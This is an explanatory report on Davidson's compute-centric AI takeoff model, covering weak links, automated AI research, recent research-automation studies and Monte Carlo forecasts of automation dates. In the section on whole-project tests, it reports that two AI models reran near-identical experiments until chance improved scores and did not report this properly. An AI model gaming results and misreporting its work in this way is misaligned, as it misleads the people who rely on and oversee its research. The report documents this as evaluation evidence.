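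Fixed capital greatly reduces the gains in the table. Suppose ρ is −0.4 between capital and cognitive work, and still −0.5 among cognitive tasks. Automating half of cognitive tasks then multiplies GDP by 1.4 to 2.3, instead of 2 to 8. Automating three quarters multiplies it by 1.8 to 3.7, instead of 4 to 64.

Davidson justified a tight limit on GDP by imagining billions of copies of the smartest minds running at 100 times human speed. He thought they could speed up research enormously, but would increase the supply of goods and services by far less if they had only existing technology.

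The limit rises as capital accumulates. In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the workforce and general productivity follow fixed trends, but each step's output affects how much capital is available in the next.

### From GDP to training budgets

Higher GDP leads to larger training runs through a simple product:

spending on the largest run = world GDP × share of GDP spent on AI chips × share of those chips used in the run

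If AI raises GDP growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster. A larger run can train AI that automates more tasks, and the additional chips can run more copies of AI on tasks it has already automated. Both effects raise GDP further.

This feedback is weak at first. Four extra percentage points of growth a year for five years make the largest training run only 22 percent larger, which is less than 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of a 4 OOM gap. Even a sixfold rise in GDP would add only about 0.8 OOMs.

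*Takeoff speeds report* estimates when the effect becomes important, using the Cobb-Douglas version of the model. If effective compute doubles or triples each year (a continuous rate of 100 percent) and AI has automated a share f of cognitive tasks, its contribution to annual GDP growth is:

0.5 × f × 100 percent

The 0.5 is the share of output that comes from cognitive work. When f is about 45 percent, AI's contribution passes 22 percent, Davidson's figure for growth in chip spending after wake-up. When f is 60 percent, it passes 30 percent, a common definition of explosive growth. Both values of f would be higher with weak links included. For research on chips and algorithms, the corresponding point comes earlier, at about 25 percent automation.

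Davidson considers his treatment of chip spending conservative. He assumes that AI speeds up chip manufacturing only as much as it speeds up the rest of the economy, although high demand for chips would probably draw AI into that industry first.

The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields. Davidson expects this effect to matter less at first than AI's direct production of goods and services. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, whereas doubling research effort only doubles the speed of technological progress. He cites an estimate that, across the economy, each doubling of cumulative research produces only a third of a doubling in productivity.

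### Evidence for weak links

Davidson calls the evidence for his value of ρ only weakly relevant. Jones and Tonetti provide a better basis for choosing one. In the January 2026 draft of their paper, they use an elasticity of 0.5, which corresponds to a ρ of −1. They note that literature surveys typically find a median elasticity of substitution of around 0.5 between capital and labour. They also cite Oberfield and Raval (2021), who found 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025), who found about 0.4 to 0.5.

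These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when machines become cheaper, which makes it easier to substitute capital for labour than to substitute one task for another. Jones and Tonetti therefore conclude that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 or lower. Davidson's value of 0.67 is near the top of the range, so his greatest gains are probably too high. With an elasticity of 0.5, the greatest gain is the square of the least gain, rather than the cube as it is with 0.67.

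The income that computers earn is independent evidence for weak links. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing power fell faster than its use grew, as an elasticity below 1 predicts. *Takeoff speeds report* notes a similar pattern across industries, with education and healthcare growing as a share of GDP while agriculture, which is easier to automate, has shrunk.

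All this evidence comes from gradual change. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a critique of a forecast by Matthew Barnett, argues that a CES function fitted to past variation is not designed for a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce. Substitution might be easy at first and then become much harder. In the critique's example, output rises 300-fold if the elasticity between remote and other work is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5. Historical data can therefore support the claim that weak links exist, but it doesn't show how much they would limit output when AI labour becomes extremely abundant.

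Jones and Tonetti also use their model to estimate how much past growth depended on automating new tasks. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines and people had improved as they actually did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Better machines on a fixed set of tasks contribute little, because the tasks left to people limit total output.

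Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Real income cannot become infinite, so the result means only that growth would become extremely fast.

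They call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when. The numbers are also preliminary. In January, they estimated that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all productivity growth, and in March they lowered the estimate to 87 percent. The broad finding still holds after the revision, but the growth forecasts depend on an uncertain measure of how quickly automation has proceeded.

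### The dispute over explosive growth

In a report for Open Philanthropy that preceded his work on takeoff, Davidson judged growth of 30 percent a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed economic models in which AI lets capital reproduce itself. In these models, growth typically speeds up and labour's share of income falls.

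Many economists nevertheless expect weak links to delay the gains for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. He notes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Jones's work, but notes that faster medical research could be a large benefit in itself.

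Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. But the speed of automation matters just as much. In a simple version of Jones and Tonetti's model, where people are equally productive at every task, automation raises the productivity of human labour each year by:

share of remaining human tasks automated ÷ (1 − σ)

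If σ is 0.5, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises output by 4 percent a year, and automating 20 percent raises it by 40 percent. Output can therefore grow very fast despite strong bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection to Jones. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, but the post expects at least 30 percent because it predicts earlier automation. It also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once AI has automated the weak links. This is correct for human tasks, since none would be left to hold back output, but physical capital could still be scarce.

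*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) addresses that remaining limit. If free robots and AI replaced every worker, only physical constraints would limit growth, such as how quickly factories and robots could produce more of themselves. Its second part describes a fully automated sector that reinvests all its output until it dominates the economy. If such a sector started at 0.1 percent of the economy's size and doubled every year, it could match the original economy in about ten years. This answers the objection that capital is fixed, but it requires robots that can do physical work, and Davidson's model does not include them.

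Weak links in the wider economy could postpone most of AI's economic benefits but barely delay AGI, because GDP contributes only modestly to the growth of training runs. Weak links in AI research would delay AGI much more.

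## How automated research speeds up software and hardware progress

In Davidson's model, AI contributes to its own development mainly by doing research on algorithms and chips. A larger training run produces AI that can do more of the research tasks, so researchers and AI together get more done each year. Their work makes algorithms more efficient and lets each dollar buy more computation. The same budget then pays for a training run with more effective FLOP, which produces AI that can automate more research tasks.

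The formula for the gain in output also applies to research, so automating half of all research tasks at least doubles the research done in a year. This gain multiplies the effect of rising investment. If companies double their human research effort and AI doubles what that effort achieves, total research input quadruples. Davidson also assumes that after wake-up, the share of the world's computing that runs AI software researchers rises quickly to about 20 percent.

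### How much progress research buys

Davidson converts research into progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics. Progress in such a model comes from research, but each further improvement takes more work than the last. He fitted it to past data and got:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^1.25

FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative research input)^5

Each doubling of cumulative software research therefore brings 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, a factor of 2.4, and each doubling of cumulative hardware research brings 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar, a factor of 32. But cumulative spending on hardware research was growing at only about 5 percent a year, doubling every 14 years, so FLOP per dollar grew at 5 × 5 = 25 percent a year.

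The software figure is less certain. Most studies of particular algorithms found that efficiency doubled every one to two years, faster than the two and a half years that Davidson assumed. If efficiency actually doubled every 15 months, the same history of research input would imply a return of 2.5 instead of 1.25. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses newer data in which algorithmic efficiency and research input both roughly triple each year. Both growth rates are far above Davidson's, but their ratio gives a similar return of about 1.

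To see what automation does, suppose cumulative software research is growing at 25 percent a year, Davidson's figure for the period after wake-up. Software efficiency then grows at 1.25 × 25 = 31 percent a year and doubles every 2.2 years. Now AI takes over half of the research tasks and doubles the work done each year:

1. Cumulative research initially grows at 50 percent a year instead of 25.
2. Software efficiency grows at 1.25 × 50 = 62.5 percent a year and would double in 1.1 years.
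3. If AI automates nothing more, the advantage shrinks, because the new research is being added to an ever larger total. After five years, software efficiency is growing at about 37 percent a year, not far above the original 31.
4. Over those five years, software becomes 9.4 times as efficient. Without AI it would have become 4.8 times as efficient.

A single step of automation speeds up progress temporarily, but leaves software and hardware lastingly more advanced than they would otherwise have been. Progress continues to accelerate only if AI keeps taking over more tasks, or if better software lets much more AI labour run on the same chips.

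The second case matters once AI does all software research. If algorithms become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With a return of 1.25, doubling cumulative research makes software 2.4 times as efficient, so annual research input grows by the same factor. The next doubling requires only twice as much work, so it takes 16 percent less time. With a return of 0.8, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last. Software progress can therefore accelerate on its own only if the return is above 1, and the estimates of 1 and 1.25 are too close to that threshold to show whether it is.

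### What slows the loop

Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and cannot build on results the others have not yet produced. Davidson represents this with a parallelisation penalty, which ranks third in his sensitivity analysis among the inputs that affect takeoff speed. If the penalty raises research effort to the power 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their useful output by 1.6, and multiplying the number by 100 multiplies output by only 25. The penalty matters especially for AI because spare chips make it easy to run many copies in parallel, though running each copy faster would avoid much of it.

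Software researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the model, this computing power plays the same role as machines and buildings in the wider economy, so a limited supply can hold back progress no matter how many AI researchers are running.

Hardware research needs physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment could speed it up about 100 times, whereas it could raise GDP sixfold. Other limits would almost certainly take effect before hardware research reached that ceiling. If annual hardware research rose a hundredfold, cumulative research would be six times as large after one year, and the fitted return would imply a 7,800-fold improvement in FLOP per dollar. The chip industry could not deliver that in a year, because a new design may require new factories and the old chips stay in use. AI could shorten the delay by raising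 the output of existing factories or speeding up the construction of new ones.

### Why AI may automate research first

The model's thresholds are slightly lower for research on chips and algorithms, so AI that can automate 20 percent of all cognitive tasks may already have automated 40 percent of research tasks. In the formula for the smallest gain, automating 40 percent of research tasks multiplies research input by 1.67, compared with 1.25 for 20 percent.

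It is reasonable to expect such a lead in software research because researchers do nearly all of it on computers, much of it is programming, and many experiments produce a score that a program can check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, such as in making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, which are expensive to test. The lead may therefore apply to only part of the research that matters.

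AI's contribution makes the best-guess takeoff about 2.5 times faster. Davidson found that a very simple model gives nearly the same answer. One version starts at 20 percent automation, so people's share of research tasks falls from 80 percent to zero. Without AI's help, this happens at a steady rate and takes 0.8 units of time. With AI's help, research speeds up as people concentrate on fewer tasks. When they do a share x of the tasks, each step takes x times as long as it would without AI. The total time is then 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units, which makes the process 2.5 times faster. The agreement is partly luck, because this version leaves out diminishing returns and the extra work AI can do on tasks it has already automated.

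### Tasks automated and speed gained

Researchers have measured how much faster people work with AI, how much they produce and how quickly new models improve. Nobody has measured the share of research tasks, weighted by value, that AI has automated. These quantities can differ greatly.

The most careful evidence on how AI affects working speed comes from randomised trials. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

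METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. This also makes further trials of this kind difficult.

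Surveys give higher figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic report on one of its Claude models, which gave a figure of about 4 times. The first trial is a reason to distrust such self-reports. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

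Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The effect on research is hard to infer, because an eightfold increase in code is compatible with a much smaller increase in progress. Suppose engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needed its share of that work. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the speed-up from Anthropic's code output. In the discussion of that analysis, one reader suggested that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

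The broadest estimate covers one company's whole rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), its main finding is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's work on research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the estimate.

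This result supports the idea that the feedback loop exists, but it also shows why a count of automated tasks can mislead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work. If AI had automated 90 percent of research by value, Davidson's formula would give at least a tenfold increase in research input. A twofold increase corresponds to automating at most half of research by value, unless a bottleneck such as computing power for experiments is holding research back. The decisions people still make are probably worth far more than the average decision.

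### Tests of AI as a researcher

Recent experiments help identify which parts of research AI can do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The tested model planned each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. The test used eight AI research problems, each with a clear score, and a limit of 40 hours on one chip. It compared 20 models with 24 human experts working under the same limits, using the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

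Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In a typical run, that means matching the expert's final score after about 17 hours instead of 40. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before then.

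The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly than the speed at which they reached a good answer. Measured against the experts' results after the full 40 hours, quality doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result reflects the problems more than a difference between people and AI.

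Other studies tested whether AI could carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and neither reported this properly. People would have to check such work closely, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

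The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still failed to match its results. The difficulty was therefore in both thinking of the idea and carrying it out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent questions from two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time for each question. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the results. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half its budget for model use. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the research, it added caveats instead of changing the design.

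Kirgis and colleagues studied only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The researchers repeated one case with a different model and software and saw nearly all the same failures. By late 2026, developers had replaced the models used in this study and in Owen and Bye's main comparison, so the exact scores are out of date.

More recent work shows the same weaknesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with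 experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time.

AI can now do much of the programming in AI research, and it can choose good experiments when someone supplies a clear problem and a reliable way to score results. It is much weaker at choosing the problem and judging whether the answer is worth having, so these tasks are the likely bottlenecks.

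### Whether experiments prevent a software-only acceleration

If the supply of chips stopped growing, better algorithms could still increase the number of AI systems doing research, but they would have to share the same computing power for experiments. Davidson still thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating after AGI until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude. He accepted that this could be prevented if experiments needed a lot of computing power or if training runs lasting months had to be repeated.

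Experiments already use a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold but the chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a tenth as much computing for experiments. How much this would slow research depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well it can in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

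One way around the shortage is to choose better experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes good judgment about experiments as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks better tests learns more from each hour of chip time. The 2.3-fold advantage in *TasteVal* is direct evidence that AI can provide this judgment. But each *TasteVal* experiment fit on one chip, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. Experiments at a leading laboratory can be far larger, and their results are often harder to interpret. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few problems the drop could have been due to chance.

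Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research per point × points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is about 1, and multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if the product of these two numbers and the fractional gain in research productivity per point exceeds 1. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. The estimate based on reported gains in engineers' productivity is about 9 percent, which gives a product of only about 1 × 6.5 × 0.09 = 0.59.

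A loop below that threshold can still speed up progress substantially. If every improvement leads to a further improvement 0.59 times as large, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or 2.4 times the original. AI could therefore more than double the long-run rate of algorithmic progress, but that progress would still depend on people and companies continuing to supply more researchers and chips. The 9 percent figure is based largely on self-reported gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

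Jaffe and Sherburn added their own measurements to this calculation. Since late 2025, each point had raised the efficiency of experiments by about 15 percent. If AI ran the entire laboratory and this trend carried over to large experiments, the acceleration would sustain itself across most of the plausible range for the other inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would do so only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. The case for a software-only acceleration therefore depends on nearly complete automation of research, which still seems some way off, judging by the tests of whole projects.

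Improvement could also stop after a short burst. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency. AI may improve this code quickly, but it can at most double its speed. Progress would then slow unless AI also became good at improving algorithms with more room for gains.

METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck strong enough to stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the company's experience does not show what would happen with a fixed supply. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test, in which laboratories would randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power. Because this would be expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice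 the computing power, or both.

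## The dates and durations the 2023 model produced

With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, the model predicts that AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in about 2039 and all of them in 2044. In each of the simulation's short time steps, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The model then divides the world's workers, capital and computing power among producing goods and services, improving chips and improving algorithms. Production determines how many new chips join the existing stock, and research determines how good the chips and algorithms are. The next step begins with a larger training run.

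### From wake-up to full automation

At first AI contributes so little that people's work and investors' money drive nearly all progress. To estimate when this changes, *Takeoff speeds report* applies its formula for AI's contribution to GDP growth, which ignores weak links, to research as well:

AI's contribution to growth = share of work not done by capital × share of tasks automated × growth of effective compute

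In this version, capital's share of the work is zero in software research, 30 percent in hardware research and 50 percent in the general economy. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, AI adds the following percentage points to annual growth. The last row gives the growth from people and investors after wake-up.

| Share of tasks automated | Software research input | Hardware research input | Chip spending |
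|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 percent | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| *People and investors* | *25* | *17* | *22* |

Wake-up comes at 6 percent automation. Investment starts to grow faster, but AI's own contribution is still small.

Takeoff begins at 20 percent automation, when the largest training run reaches 10^32 effective FLOP. At that point, AI adds almost as much to the growth of research as people do. It may add more, because AI in the model can automate research somewhat earlier than other work.

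AI can automate half of all tasks at 5.2 × 10^33 FLOP, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) into the 4-OOM gap. By then it adds twice as much to research growth as people do, and slightly more to chip spending than investors do. Progress is fastest over the remaining 2.3 OOMs, because each larger training run produces AI that does more of the research for the next. Near full automation, effective compute grows much faster than 100 percent a year, so the figures for that stage are too low. The software line on the interactive model's graph becomes almost vertical.

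The whole crossing takes five years, an average of 0.8 OOMs a year.

### Eight, twelve, five and three years

Davidson's summary contains several estimates of how long takeoff lasts. They come from successive versions of the same calculation.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with rising investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI doing research and production | 5 years |
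| Random inputs, which have a median gap of 3.3 OOMs | about 4 years |
| Random inputs, also allowing for research to be easier to automate | about 3 years |

The last two rows are medians over thousands of runs. They are lower partly because Davidson discards wide gaps that conflict with what AI could already do, and partly because some runs make AI research much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI already does most of that research when takeoff begins.

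An appendix to *Takeoff speeds report* gives a takeoff of 14 years instead of 12 for the best-guess run without AI's help. It also shows that the speedup from AI's help, usually summarized as about 2.5 times, varies widely. In a scenario with a short wait for AGI, AI's help cuts takeoff from 16.5 years to 3.7, which is 4.5 times faster. With conservative values for the other inputs, it cuts takeoff only from 46.5 years to 27. Oddly, takeoff without AI's help lasts longer in the early-AGI scenario than in the best-guess one.

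### How the Monte Carlo analysis draws its inputs

To show how uncertain the forecast is, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo analysis.

Most inputs have a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, which makes takeoff faster. Half of the draws fall on each side of the best guess. For example, growth in chip spending after wake-up has a best guess of 22 percent a year and a range of 10 to 40 percent, so half of its draws lie between 10 and 22 percent. Draws within that half are spread evenly on a log scale, so a quarter of all draws lie below √(10 × 22), or about 15 percent. The AGI requirement is instead drawn from Davidson's adjusted version of the Bio Anchors distribution.

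The inputs are not independent. Davidson considers three correlations the most important:

- Investment in different parts of AI tends to grow together, so fast growth in software research usually comes with fast growth in hardware research. This correlation is strong.
- A high AGI requirement tends to come with a wide gap. This correlation is moderate.
- A low AGI requirement tends to come with faster growth in investment, because spending starts from a lower base. This correlation is also moderate.

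Some combinations of inputs contradict what was already known about AI. If AGI needed 10^29 FLOP and the gap were 5 orders of magnitude, 20 percent automation would need only 10^24 FLOP, less than the largest training run of early 2022. Davidson redraws the other inputs whenever a combination implies that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research, which lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

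The extreme results are less reliable than the middle ones. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which produces too many extreme outcomes. But his method never draws a value outside an input's range, which has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's published code, *Full Takeoff Model*, describes the ends of each range as 5th and 95th percentiles, so values beyond them should sometimes occur.

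### Arrival dates and durations

The table shows results for a median AGI requirement of about 10^36 FLOP and for the lower alternative of about 10^31 FLOP. The durations cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

| Percentile | Full automation, 10^36 | Full automation, 10^31 | Years of takeoff, 10^36 | Years of takeoff, 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
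| 20 | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| 99 | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28 | 20 |

Lowering the training compute requirement by five orders of magnitude makes the median date almost ten years earlier and shortens the median takeoff by about 40 percent. Nearly a tenth of the runs with the lower requirement can be ruled out because they have AI able to do all cognitive work by December 2026, when it still could not.

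With the higher requirement, *Monte Carlo analysis* gives median dates of 2036.6 for wake-up and 2038.3 for 20 percent automation. The median date for full automation is five years after the date for 20 percent automation, but the table gives a median duration of 2.9 years. The run with the median date for one milestone usually doesn't have the median date for the other, so subtracting the medians doesn't give the median duration. The durations also leave out the 11 percent of runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, many of which would have long takeoffs.

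The length of takeoff depends somewhat on how one defines it. For research tasks alone, the median is 4.3 years, because AI starts automating research earlier. Total cognitive work takes a median of 2.1 years to rise from 2 to 10 times what people could do without AI. Annual economic growth takes 2.4 years to rise from 5 to 20 percent.

Takeoff is slow in 74 percent of runs by Christiano's definition, which compares successive doublings of world output. The median takeoff still lasts less than three years, so a takeoff that is slow by this definition can leave very little time to respond.

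Looking back from full automation shows how late the acceleration comes. These are median doubling times in years, from the analysis with the higher requirement:

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Ten years before full automation, better chips and algorithms together raise effective compute by about 0.2 OOMs a year. The rate is 0.24 five years before full automation, 0.5 two years before, and 2.5 in the final year. Someone who extrapolated from the rate five years before full automation would badly underestimate later progress.

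Davidson calculates each median separately, so a row does not describe any single run. He also thinks the model makes world output grow too fast, because it leaves out delays in using AI.

### Comparison with Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors gives a median date of 2053 for AGI when it uses the same distribution of training requirements, ten years later than Davidson's model. Davidson also compares single runs with fixed requirements:

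| AGI requirement | Gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

(The summary gives the difference in the last row as 8 years, although the two dates are 12 years apart.)

Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI that falls short of AGI, and another two to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. In Bio Anchors, that spending grows by 3 percent a year after it reaches about $200 billion, while in Davidson's model it keeps doubling about every three years until it reaches its ceiling.

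These effects add up to eight years, but the dates for 10^36 FLOP differ by six. Other parts of Davidson's model delay AGI, which presumably explains the two-year difference. The change is also larger than the table shows, because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, while Davidson's are for the harder goal of automating every cognitive task.

### Why several dates and durations circulate

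People cite the model's result as 2040, 2043, 2044 or 2045, and its takeoff as 3, 3.6 or 5 years. Most of these figures measure slightly different things.

| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2043 and 3 years | Medians of the Monte Carlo analysis in the June 2023 report |
| 2044 and 5 years | One run with every input at its best guess |
| 2045 and 3.6 years | Medians in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* |
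| "Around 2040" | The 2023 forecast as *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* recalls it |

The 2045 median is the hardest figure to explain. It must come from a different version of the model or different inputs. The *Description* page presents its results as conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, but leaving out runs with later dates would move the median earlier than 2043.

The difference between using 2020 and 2022 algorithms as the base is too small to explain it, because progress in the model after wake-up covers that factor of 1.7 in well under a year.

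"Around 2040" may be 2043, rounded. It could also come from a run that lets developers use more runtime compute in place of training compute, which would move the best-guess date from 2044 to about 2039.

The best short summary of the model's forecast is 2043 and about three years, because these figures reflect the uncertainty in the inputs. The 2044 run is more useful for understanding how the model works.

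### Which inputs matter most

To rank the inputs, Davidson and Epoch AI changed one at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and kept the rest at their best guesses. Davidson concluded that these seven have the most influence on takeoff speed, in descending order:

1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallelisation penalty on research.
4. Software returns.
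5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the research tasks that AI can't yet do hold back progress.
7. How far extra runtime compute can replace training compute.

The AGI requirement comes first because it affects both the size of the gap and how fast developers can cross it. A low requirement limits how wide the gap can be and leaves developers more room to concentrate the world's chips on one training run during takeoff. Many of the takeoffs that last less than a year result from this combination. Takeoffs of more than ten years need a wide gap and less room to concentrate chips. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson found it hard to get one without an AGI requirement of at least 10^38 FLOP.

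The ranking depends on how wide a range he gave each input, so an input can rank high because he was very unsure of it. Some inputs matter more for the date than for the length of takeoff. For instance, AGI would arrive two to five years earlier if algorithms for AGI improved faster than his cautious assumption of one doubling every 2.5 years.

Testing one input at a time can also mislead. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Schneider-Joseph points out that an input may matter little when the others are at their best guesses but a lot when they are not. For example, the parallelisation penalty should matter more when many AI researchers work in parallel. He proposes averaging each input's effect over many values of the others and testing inputs in pairs. Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "superficial".

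He also asked for a test of the whole model against history, such as starting it in 2012 and comparing its next ten years with what happened. Even that would be a weak test because Davidson chose some of the inputs to fit those years, so Schneider-Joseph also suggested picking out surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The Monte Carlo percentiles measure how the results vary with the inputs and do not include the chance that the equations are wrong.

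### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson used his judgment to adjust the results for what the model leaves out. He raised the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about 10 percentage points, mostly to account for sudden jumps, and generally lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent to account for practical delays.

| Percentile | Monte Carlo, all cognitive tasks | Davidson, all cognitive tasks | Davidson, research tasks |
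|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50 | 2.9 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80 | 7.6 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90 | 12.5 years | 20 years | 25 years |

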